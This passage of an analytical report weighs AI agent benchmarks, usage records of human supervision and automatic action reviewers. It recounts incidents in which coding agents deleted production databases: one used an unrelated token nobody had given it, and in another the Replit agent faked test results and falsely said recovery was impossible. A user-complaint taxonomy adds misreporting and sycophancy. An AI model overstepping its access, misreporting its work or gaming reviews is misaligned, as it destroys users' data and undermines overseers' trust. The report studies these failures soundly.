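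A score of 65 per cent would also mean something different for the clerk's emails than for a research report. If an agent handled 65 per cent of 200 separate emails correctly, 130 customers would have the right details on file, whereas a report that meets 65 per cent of its requirements is still unfinished and may not save any time. In the February test, Ho gave Claude about forty comments on its article over two rounds, and still preferred to start again.

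The average would probably have been higher if Epoch had kept the basic chart task, which it dropped because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right. If the score on that task had been 100 per cent and the average on the other 11 had been 65, the overall average would have been about 68. A test that drops tasks once models master them will always show models falling short, even as they take over more of the work.

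The chart task also shows how narrow a safe claim can be. In the same round of tests, Epoch asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style. The model crammed in so much information that the graphic failed to communicate, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. Somebody who heard that Epoch had automated charts might also hand over graphic design, which the model wasn't ready to do.

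None of the six models in Hong's November test met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two were about level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. A company choosing between them by the index would have expected no difference. The 17-point gap is uncertain because it comes from only 11 tasks. If the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average would have a standard error of about 7.5 points.

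A single index can hide large differences because it averages over different skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the earlier models. Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra reached a record 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. Fable is therefore the better choice for a company that wants software, despite its lower overall score.

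In November, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Work can therefore meet the standard for a contractor without meeting the one for an employee, and a company that already buys such work from contractors could reasonably use the lower standard. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so it is risky to let a model judge whether its own output still needs human review.

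Epoch's results are good evidence of how well models do Epoch's own work, but most of those tasks call for judgement and take a skilled person some time. A model that fails to design a good experiment may still be excellent at simple tasks such as entering invoices.

### Agents' Last Exam from June to September

People on both sides of the dispute have quoted scores from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which introduced the benchmark in June, describes more than a thousand long professional tasks developed with over 250 experts. It reports an average full pass rate below 1 per cent on the hardest tier. Further scores appeared in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) in July and in OpenAI's launch table for Astra in September. The scores rise steeply, but they don't all measure the same thing.

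| Where the score appeared | System | Tasks | Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents' Last Exam*, June | Average of the systems tested | Hardest tier | Full pass | Below 1% |
| *Claude's Benchmark Problems* | Claude Fable 5 | Those it answered itself | Pass rate | 22.8% |
| PYMNTS, July | GPT-5.5 | All | No partial credit | 26.2% |
| PYMNTS, July | Average of the systems tested | Hardest tier | No partial credit | 2.6% |
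| PYMNTS, July | Claude Opus 4.7 | Hardest tier | No partial credit | 0% |
| OpenAI, September | Claude Fable 5 | Not stated | Not stated | 48.7% |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Not stated | 59.3% |

One system did score zero on the hardest tier of tasks, but GPT-5.5 passed 8.6 per cent of that tier, so the zero doesn't describe AI agents in general. The averages of 2.6 per cent and below 1 per cent can't both describe the same tasks and systems. The difference may come from a later version of the benchmark, since its builders keep adding tasks, or from a different selection of systems.

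"Fail 3 out of 4" is a fair summary of GPT-5.5's score of 26.2 per cent. But the assignments, which include building a financial model and designing a part for a factory, would take a person hours to weeks, and the agent failed an assignment if a single deliverable was missing or wrong. Suppose each assignment had ten requirements, and an agent met each of them 87.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all ten on about 26 per cent of assignments, so it would be accurate to report either that it fails about three out of four assignments or that it meets seven-eighths of the requirements.

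Partial credit is better for tracking progress, because under an all-or-nothing rule a model that improves with every release still scores zero until it passes. The full pass rate is more relevant to a company deciding whether to stop checking the model's work, because somebody has to find and fix whatever is missing.

With OpenAI's table, the best reported score on Agents' Last Exam more than doubled between July and September, but better models explain only part of the increase. Fable 5 scored 22.8 per cent in the earlier test and 48.7 per cent in OpenAI's table, under the same model name, so the two tests must have differed in their tasks, scoring or conditions. OpenAI gives only the name of Agents' Last Exam, although for another benchmark in the table it states the version, the subset and the use of partial scores.

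Scores are safest to compare within one table. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 10.6 points higher than Fable 5 and 3.8 higher than Claude Opus 5, a much smaller advance than the jump from 26.2 to 59.3 suggests. If the earlier rules lowered Astra's score in the same proportion as Fable 5's, Astra would score about 28 per cent, but the proportion may differ between the two models.

### Tedious computer work and a partial score

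OpenAI's claim that Astra can take over tedious computer work rests partly on *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tasks on 31 websites and a range of desktop programs. Judging by the instructions and setup, about two-thirds of the tasks need at least two applications. In these tasks, an agent has to carry information from one application to the next and keep it consistent until the end, as the clerk does when carrying an address from an email to the database.

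Astra scored 72.6 per cent, compared with 65.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2 for Claude Opus 5. The score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. An agent could therefore get 72.6 per cent by finishing that share of the tasks and making no progress on the others, or by doing 72.6 per cent of every task and finishing none. A company could give the first agent real work if it had a way to spot the failures, but the second would leave every record only partly updated. Astra is presumably somewhere in between, but the score isn't enough to tell where.

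The score also comes from a subset of tasks that work without internet access. That makes the test easier to repeat, but many companies keep their customer records in an online service, which may respond slowly, log the agent out or change its layout overnight.

The test is harder than the clerk's job in other ways too. Astra spent about 40 minutes on each task in OpenAI's simulations, while changing a phone number involves one email and one field. Its error rate on such a change could be far lower than its OSWorld score suggests. So OpenAI may be right about tedious tasks, but OSWorld is weak evidence for its claim. A more direct test would measure the share of tedious tasks that Astra completes in full.

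Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a benchmark from Zapier, whose software connects business applications. That was the highest score yet, but the size of the improvement is unclear because sources disagree on GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI gives 18.1 per cent, which puts Astra about 23 points ahead. Wade Foster of Zapier, in a post that eChai Ventures republished, gives 28.8 per cent, which reduces the lead to about 13 points.

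OpenAI also tested the models on computer tasks chosen because they were likely to provoke misbehaviour. Astra had a bad outcome on 2.4 per cent of them and Sol on 22.0 per cent. Ordinary office tasks should cause fewer, so a company can't use 2.4 per cent as its own rate. In the same test, an automatic reviewer cut Sol's rate by four-fifths, to 4.3 per cent, but Astra's by only a quarter, to 1.8 per cent. The difference for Astra is small enough to be partly chance. If it is real, the reviewer caught a smaller share of bad outcomes as the model improved, and a company that measured its reviewer on an old model would overestimate what the reviewer catches on a new one.

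### METR's time horizons

METR, like Ord, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model may need far less time. METR has a model attempt a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as task length increases. The 50 per cent time horizon, which corresponds to Ord's half-life, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

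People quote the 50 per cent figure because it is the easiest to measure well. Successes and failures are both common near the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so a moderate number of tasks is enough to locate it. An estimate of the 99 per cent horizon would depend on a few failures among short tasks. If 2 per cent of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would not reach 99 per cent at any length.

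METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter. Its first published figures for GPT-5, in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, a few months later, they were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon had doubled, while the 80 per cent horizon had grown by two minutes. If the failure rate per minute were constant, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent one. It was less than a fifth for GPT-5 and about an eleventh for Opus 4.5.

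Models have improved a great deal since then. In February 2026, Ho expected a 50 per cent horizon of roughly a day by the end of the year. If the ratios for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 still held, a model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 45 to 90 minutes. That rate would still be far too low for a company to stop checking, since it would leave 40 wrong records in the clerk's batch of 200.

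Horizons are also much shorter for work on a computer screen than for software. In Ho's example, a model with a five-hour horizon in software could have a three-minute horizon on screen. But Ho notes that both horizons have grown at about the same rate, so the shorter one should not stay at three minutes for long.

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One difficulty is inherent in the method. If a model solves nearly every task in the set, the curve no longer crosses 50 per cent within the data, so METR has to find longer tasks and establish how long they take people. This work doesn't make the figures more useful for simple tasks, which lie at the other end of the curve.

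### A proof about primes and a silly answer

OpenAI launched Astra together with a new result about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems. Latent Space reported on launch day that OpenAI's Greg Brockman was saying artificial general intelligence had arrived.

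This result shows that the model succeeded at least once with a reliable check in place. A mathematician can try an idea many times, throw away the failures and publish the one proof that survives checking. An unattended agent has to enter every invoice correctly at the first attempt, with no check, so the result does not show that the model can be left to do that work. In the same announcement, Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

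The proof also gives almost no information about the error rate that the company needs. It could have come from a model that enters one invoice in 50 wrongly or one in 5,000. The $500 firm should keep checking the first model's work but not the second's. It would learn more by testing the model on a few hundred of its own invoices.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which would raise its scores on some benchmarks without making it more useful. These are one commentator's impressions, based partly on other users' reactions. Mollick is more enthusiastic about Fable 5.2, calling it almost an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that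 people do with a computer. Even if Mollick is right, a company would still have to find out whether its own task is one of them.

Sceptics make the same mistake in reverse when they take one silly answer, such as the advice to walk to the car wash, as proof that a model can't be trusted with anything. A single failure refutes the claim that a model never makes simple mistakes, but it doesn't show how often the model makes them. If people ask a model 100 million questions a day and one answer in a million is absurd, they can post 100 new examples every day. An invoice error rate of one in a million would be 2,500 times lower than the rate at which the $500 firm should stop checking.

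Some sceptics also rely on outdated figures. In November 2026, a reader responded to Epoch's test by citing the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent had automated 2.5 per cent of projects, although the best rate had been 16.1 per cent since July. Even at that rate, the best agent failed to automate about 84 per cent of the projects. But a company that wants its invoices processed can learn little from an agent's failures at architecture and animation, or from its success with prime numbers.

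## Usage records of how people supervise agents

Companies that sell agents can see from usage records how often customers approve an action, interrupt the agent or let it run alone. Most tests can't measure this, because nobody supervises the agent during the test. But usage records rarely show whether the finished work was right.

### Anthropic's study of a million actions

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the company can follow a whole session and see when the user steps in. The other is the interface through which thousands of companies build Claude into their own software. It covers many more kinds of work, but Anthropic can't link the requests into sessions, so it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions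 such as running a command or sending a message, and analysed each one separately.

To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the calls instead of reading them itself. Claude judged how complex the goal was, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo the action. Where Anthropic could check the results, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person when there was none. The figures for human involvement are therefore probably too high, but they also leave out any review that a customer's staff does later in software Anthropic can't see.

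Some human involvement was present in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. The difference doesn't mean that simple tasks need more supervision. "Involvement" is also a loose term. A clerk who pastes in a customer's email and asks the agent to update the record might count as involved without ever looking at the change.

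Only 0.8 per cent of the calls looked like irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, and an agent may take dozens of actions in one task. A reversible mistake also does lasting damage if nobody notices it. A company can restore an overwritten phone number only if it still has the old one and finds out that the new one is wrong.

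Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from the user's request until the agent stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

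That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of careful monitoring. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without interrupting. Only 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing information or a correction, and 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, they give the agent missing information or a correction mid-task in about 3 per cent of turns.

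The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who got poor results from the agent early on had probably stopped using it by then. Because Claude Code asked for approval by default, some of the increase may also come from people learning that they could turn the requests off.

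### Do people hold capable models back?

Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang" from these records, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make a similar argument. If they are right, many companies check their models' work more than they need to.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest in every thousand Claude Code turns, meaning the 99.9th percentile of how long it works before stopping, went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, without a jump at each new model, so Anthropic concludes that existing models could already do more than people were asking of them. But the increase would also be smooth if people had gradually stopped checking. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number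 of users was doubling. Turn length also doesn't measure whether the resulting program works. Anthropic compares these turns with METR's 50 per cent time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that the two figures measure different things.

Anthropic does have data on results from its own employees' use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. Even if its judgments were correct, these figures suggest only that employees gave the agent more freedom as its work improved. To show that employees were giving it too little freedom, Anthropic would have to compare similar tasks done with more and less supervision.

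Fewer interventions can be a sign of better work. *SWE-Together* (2026) replays real programming sessions with simulated users and finds that the best-performing agents need the fewest corrections. But real users, unlike simulated ones, get tired or busy, so when they intervene less, the agent may have improved or they may have stopped checking its work.

The claim is also hard to apply to office work, because software accounts for nearly half of the tool calls and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent. Anthropic notes that work in law, medicine and finance can be harder to check than software. Anthropic sells the model, so it benefits if customers conclude that they can hand more work to it. It published most of the caveats needed to judge the claim, but outsiders can't check the data.

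Independent records show much more correction than Anthropic's interruption rate suggests. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In Claude Code, users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns, but they rejected the result, corrected it or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of turns. Claude stopped to ask a question in only about 3 per cent of turns, whereas Anthropic had found that it asks more often than people interrupt. A language model classified the users' replies, and some of their objections were surely about taste. Even so, if users object to nearly half of what an agent delivers, it is not obvious that they are supervising it too closely.

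Newer data from Anthropic suggest that the supervisor's knowledge of the subject matters. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Sessions counted as verified successes if a model judged that the user had got what they wanted and there was hard evidence, such as a passed test. Novices in the subject had verified successes in 15 per cent of sessions, and people with at least intermediate knowledge in 28 to 33 per cent, after adjusting for the type and value of the task. Many of the other sessions may have gone well without leaving such evidence. The records can't show whether the more knowledgeable users gave clearer instructions or caught more mistakes, and Anthropic says it can't see what happened to the work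 afterwards.

People have continued to hand more work to agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. In a given week, more than 10 per cent of users run three or more agents at once, which leaves little chance of watching each one closely.

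### What it means to approve 97 per cent of requests

Claude Code used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 per cent. Anthropic thinks such a high rate means many users approve requests without reading them.

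The approval rate alone doesn't measure what share of bad requests a user catches. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user refuses 30, for an approval rate of 97 per cent. If exactly 30 were bad, a careful user may have caught them all. If 60 were bad, the user may have caught half. If 30 were bad but the user refused 30 at random, the user would probably have caught only one. Across these cases, the detection rate ranges from about 3 to 100 per cent.

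Automatic reviewers, which don't get bored, approve about as many requests as people do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports an internal OpenAI example in which software approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99 per cent. A similar reviewer at Cursor, another maker of programming tools, approves about 96 per cent. The products send different actions for review, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that most requests are safe and that a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. They don't show whether people catch the few dangerous requests, which experimenters can test by planting one.

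Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, so they read some things. But people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, and they are less likely to have a preference about a routine command. Their settings are clearer evidence that they find the permission requests a nuisance. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude not to ask again about a type of command. The most likely explanation for the 97 per cent is that most requests are safe, so people have stopped reading them closely.

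### Software that answers the requests

All three companies now offer automatic review, in which a second AI system decides whether an action may go ahead. OpenAI's agent works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act freely, and needs permission for anything outside it. In the company's example, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 needed permission, and with manual approval the user would have had to answer every request. The automatic reviewer refused seven of them. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

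At Cursor, the reviewer can open files to see what a command would do. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines and that about 7 per cent of chats are interrupted at least once. They contrast the 7 per cent with the roughly 40 per cent of actions previously blocked at some business customers. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the first figure is a share of chats and the second is a share of actions at selected companies. They give no figures on whether the agents' finished work was correct.

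Cursor has made automatic review the default for new users, and Anthropic did the same in August for new sessions on most individual and team plans. This will make later usage records harder to interpret. Users who let Claude run without manual approval in February had usually chosen to, but many now do so because they never changed the default setting.

Automatic reviewers make mistakes too. In Anthropic's early tests, its reviewer blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions but let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic said at the time that the reviewer could not replace careful human review where the stakes were high.

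Anthropic argues in its August article that the reviewer is still safer than the approval people actually give. It took sessions that its safety software had flagged and had a model grade the harm in them. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review. This shows that people do let harmful actions through, but it is weaker evidence that automatic review is safer, because Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If the software flagged one in 100 manual sessions and three in 100 automatic ones, it would have found harmful actions in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 automatic ones, and automatic review would look slightly worse.

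Automatic review also has a narrower purpose than the clerk's check. It checks whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond the user's instructions, so it isn't meant to catch errors like a wrong phone number. In Anthropic's original design, the reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the material the agent had read. If an agent copied an old address from a forwarded email, that reviewer could not have compared the address with the email. A company that switches to automatic review may therefore have fewer accidental deletions but just as many unnoticed errors.

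### What happened to the work afterwards

Software projects keep public records of changes and, usually, of later repairs to faulty ones. A programmer or an agent proposes a change in a pull request, somebody may review it, and the project accepts it by merging it. Most of the available studies use pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, so they describe older agents.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code and found that they became more lenient with experience. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenth of the reviews. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think inattention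 is the best explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. If the agents were improving, it was reasonable to approve more of their work with fewer comments.

Another question is whether the code that people checked less needed more repairs. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that 4.5 per cent of merged agent changes needed a fix within 30 days. For changes from the same period, the rates were 3.7 per cent for agents and 2.3 per cent for people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's.

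Across all projects, the agent changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. Within a project, however, a change with ten times as many review comments and verdicts had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. This is probably because difficult changes attract more discussion and also contain more mistakes, not because review makes code worse. A company that compared its checked and unchecked invoices could be misled in the same way, because clerks tend to check the ones that look odd.

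The result also depends on what counts as a correction. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 6.1 per cent of Codex's changes were followed by a reversal within 90 days, compared with 14.5 per cent of changes by Devin, another programming agent, and 11.5 per cent of changes by humans. But in Takerngsaksiri's study, which used a smaller set of popular projects, Codex had the highest rate of fixes of the five agents. Kraishan searched for reversals that touched the file a change had edited most, so some may have undone a different change to that file.

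Review records are incomplete because, as *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) warns, a maintainer may inspect a change without leaving a comment. Among the agent changes with a recorded review, 57.6 per cent had been reviewed only by other agents. Projects also merge people's changes without human review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the average project did so for 30.5 per cent of people's changes and 34.5 per cent of agents' changes.

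Security flaws are a useful test of supervision because they can go unnoticed for a long time. Baumann and colleagues ran a scanner over code from the more recent sessions in their data. The scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines where the agent had written practically everything, 0.15 where person and agent had shared the writing, and 0.12 where the person had written it all. Users kept 65 per cent of the agent's code when it wrote practically everything and 56 per cent when they shared the writing. That would fit with weaker checking, but users who left the writing to the agent objected to its output about as often as the others did. They may also have been working on different kinds of program. In Kraishan's older data, by contrast, suspicious patterns appeared in 2.9 per cent of agents' changes and 4.6 per cent of people's.

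None of these studies follows routine office work. For the customer emails, a comparable record would list which changes the clerk checked and which someone later had to correct. It would still omit errors that nobody had found yet, such as a wrong phone number that nobody had tried to call.

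## Incidents, user reports and surveys

When an agent's work goes badly wrong, the people affected sometimes publish an account, which usually contains much more detail than a log of approvals and interruptions. One of the best documented cases involves PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

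On 24 April 2026, Cursor's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers try out changes before customers see them. Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, described what followed in a post about 30 hours later, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*:

1. The agent ran into a mismatch in the login details it needed for the job.
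2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single command. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, meaning the live one with the customers' records, and the backups disappeared with it.

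The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know it could also delete storage. The volume also had the same name in staging and production, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article for IBM based partly on an interview with Crane.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

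Railway later recovered the database. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that PocketOS has all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and the agent's command had only made the backups look unavailable. Some records of the incident still reflect the first reports. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" but omits that the loss was temporary.

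Watching the agent didn't help. Crane told Aquino about watching the nine seconds on screen and realizing what had happened only when text messages arrived about failing systems. Requiring a person to approve each action might have helped, but the command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, which didn't show that it was the live one. The approver would have had to notice the word "volumeDelete" and know that the job involved no deletions.

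### The agent, the token or the host

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, while some press reports blame the access that PocketOS gave the agent. Railway accepts part of the blame but also points to how agents interpret their tasks.

The case against the agent rests partly on its reply when Crane asked for an explanation. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause. The agent wrote it after the deletion, in answer to a question that implied it was at fault, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. One rule the agent quoted covers commands in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, so the rule's purpose applied to this deletion but its wording did not.

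The agent's actions are better evidence. It took a drastic step to solve a minor problem and used a token that nobody had given it for the job, where a careful engineer would have stopped to ask.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* attributes the loss to production-level access that the agent was allowed to use. The Freedom of the Press Foundation mentions a decision to give the agent access to production code. Crane says that nobody made such a decision, and that PocketOS put the agent to work in staging but left a powerful token where the agent could read it. The result for the company was the same as if it had granted access, because an agent can use any token it can find.

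Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens that work only for one workspace or one project, but admits that Railway's setup process made the most powerful kind the easiest to choose. Railway's customers also disagreed in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on the company's forum. One wrote that people should be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file, and another asked for keys with narrower permissions.

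Railway's design also made the mistake harder to undo. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to programs too. Tom's Hardware interprets the company's post as admitting some responsibility.

These explanations are compatible, because the incident required a rash agent, a powerful token it could access and a host that deleted data immediately. Blame may matter to the lawyers Crane has contacted, but a company deciding how to supervise an agent would find it more useful to know which safeguard works even if the agent is rash and nobody is paying attention. Delaying deletions is one such safeguard, and it also protects against a tired employee's mistakes. It wouldn't help much with the clerk's customer records, because silent errors can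 go unnoticed for more than 48 hours.

The case also shows that the loss in the break-even rule depends on what an agent can access as well as on its task. The job in staging was routine, and a mistake there should have done almost no harm, but the agent could access the live data.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Nine months earlier, an agent made by Replit, whose software builds programs from plain-language requests, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin's company SaaStr. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and after the agent had repeatedly been told to make no changes. The agent also reportedly produced fake data and false test results. SFist (2025) reports that the agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but this is no better an explanation than the PocketOS agent's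 confession.

The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version of the database was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and in a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the restore function had worked. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data could have been lost permanently.

In both cases, an agent doing development work reached live data, and the owner at first believed that much of the data was permanently lost. Both providers responded by changing the systems around the agent. Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better restore functions and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The Replit case is stronger evidence that instructions alone are not a reliable safeguard, because Lemkin had explicitly told the agent not to change anything. The two cases can't show whether newer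 models delete databases less often, because nobody knows how many jobs either agent completed without trouble.

### Finished tasks that users count as failures

Almost everyone would call deleting a live database a failure, but users often disagree about less dramatic cases. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what they call delegation failures, in which an agent departs from the user's expectations about how it should carry out a task. Their central point is that these failures can occur even when the agent finishes the task.

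Suppose the clerk asks an agent to change a customer's phone number, and the agent does so but also corrects a misspelt street name in the same record. One manager counts this as a success because both fields are now right. Another agrees on the facts but counts it as a failure, because nobody had authorised the second change and an agent that makes unrequested changes will eventually make a bad one. A benchmark that checks only the phone number would pass this run, while one that forbids any other change to the database would fail it.

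To find out what users complain about, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They built a list of failure types by reading posts and having a language model, GPT-5.1, look for types they had missed. The same model then searched all the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. The final list has 23 types in seven groups:

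| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Keeps running long after it has stopped making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Departs from a plan that the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports updating a file that it didn't update |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Rewrites a text when the user wanted only advice |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Agrees with whatever the user says |
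| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names and booking times |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | Marks support requests as solved before customers confirm it |

Users complain both that agents take consequential steps without asking (4.2 per cent of the failures) and that they ask when they should have carried on (1.2 per cent). No single setting will satisfy two users who want agents to have different amounts of independence.

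Failures appear in 2.7 per cent of the posts, but this is not the share of tasks that go wrong, because many posts don't describe a task at all. GPT-5.1 also missed about a third of the failures in a sample that people had labelled too, and Mittal and colleagues left out cases where the agent wasn't capable enough. An old address copied from a forwarded email might therefore not count unless the agent had also claimed to have checked it, so the table is little help in estimating how common the clerk's silent errors are.

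Changes in the shares over time are also hard to interpret. Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31 to 21 per cent of reported failures, while the share of complaints about wasted time and resources grew. Agents may have become better at following instructions, or the adherence share may have fallen only because other kinds of complaint became more common.

In the summer of 2026, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, most of them software engineers or researchers. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 types of failure and said whether they had experienced them. Of the 17 people asked about agents that keep running without making progress, 11 had experienced it. With so few people, the true share among similar users could be anywhere from about 38 to 86 per cent. The survey also counted anyone who had ever had the problem, so someone who had it once in a thousand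 tasks counts the same as someone who has it every day.

The survey shows that memory is an unreliable guide to what goes wrong. When participants tried to recall a failure of their own before reading any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 were familiar with it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The types of failure that came up most often on Reddit were not the ones that most participants had experienced, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated.

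Participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. That would make supervision less effective where it matters most, but participants were giving opinions about failures described in scenarios, and their answers don't measure what people catch. People who had experienced a failure found it less serious and easier to notice than people who had only read about it. They may have learned to cope with it, for instance by inspecting the changes themselves instead of trusting the agent's summary. But the people with the worst results may have dropped out, a caveat that also applies to Claude Code's most experienced users.

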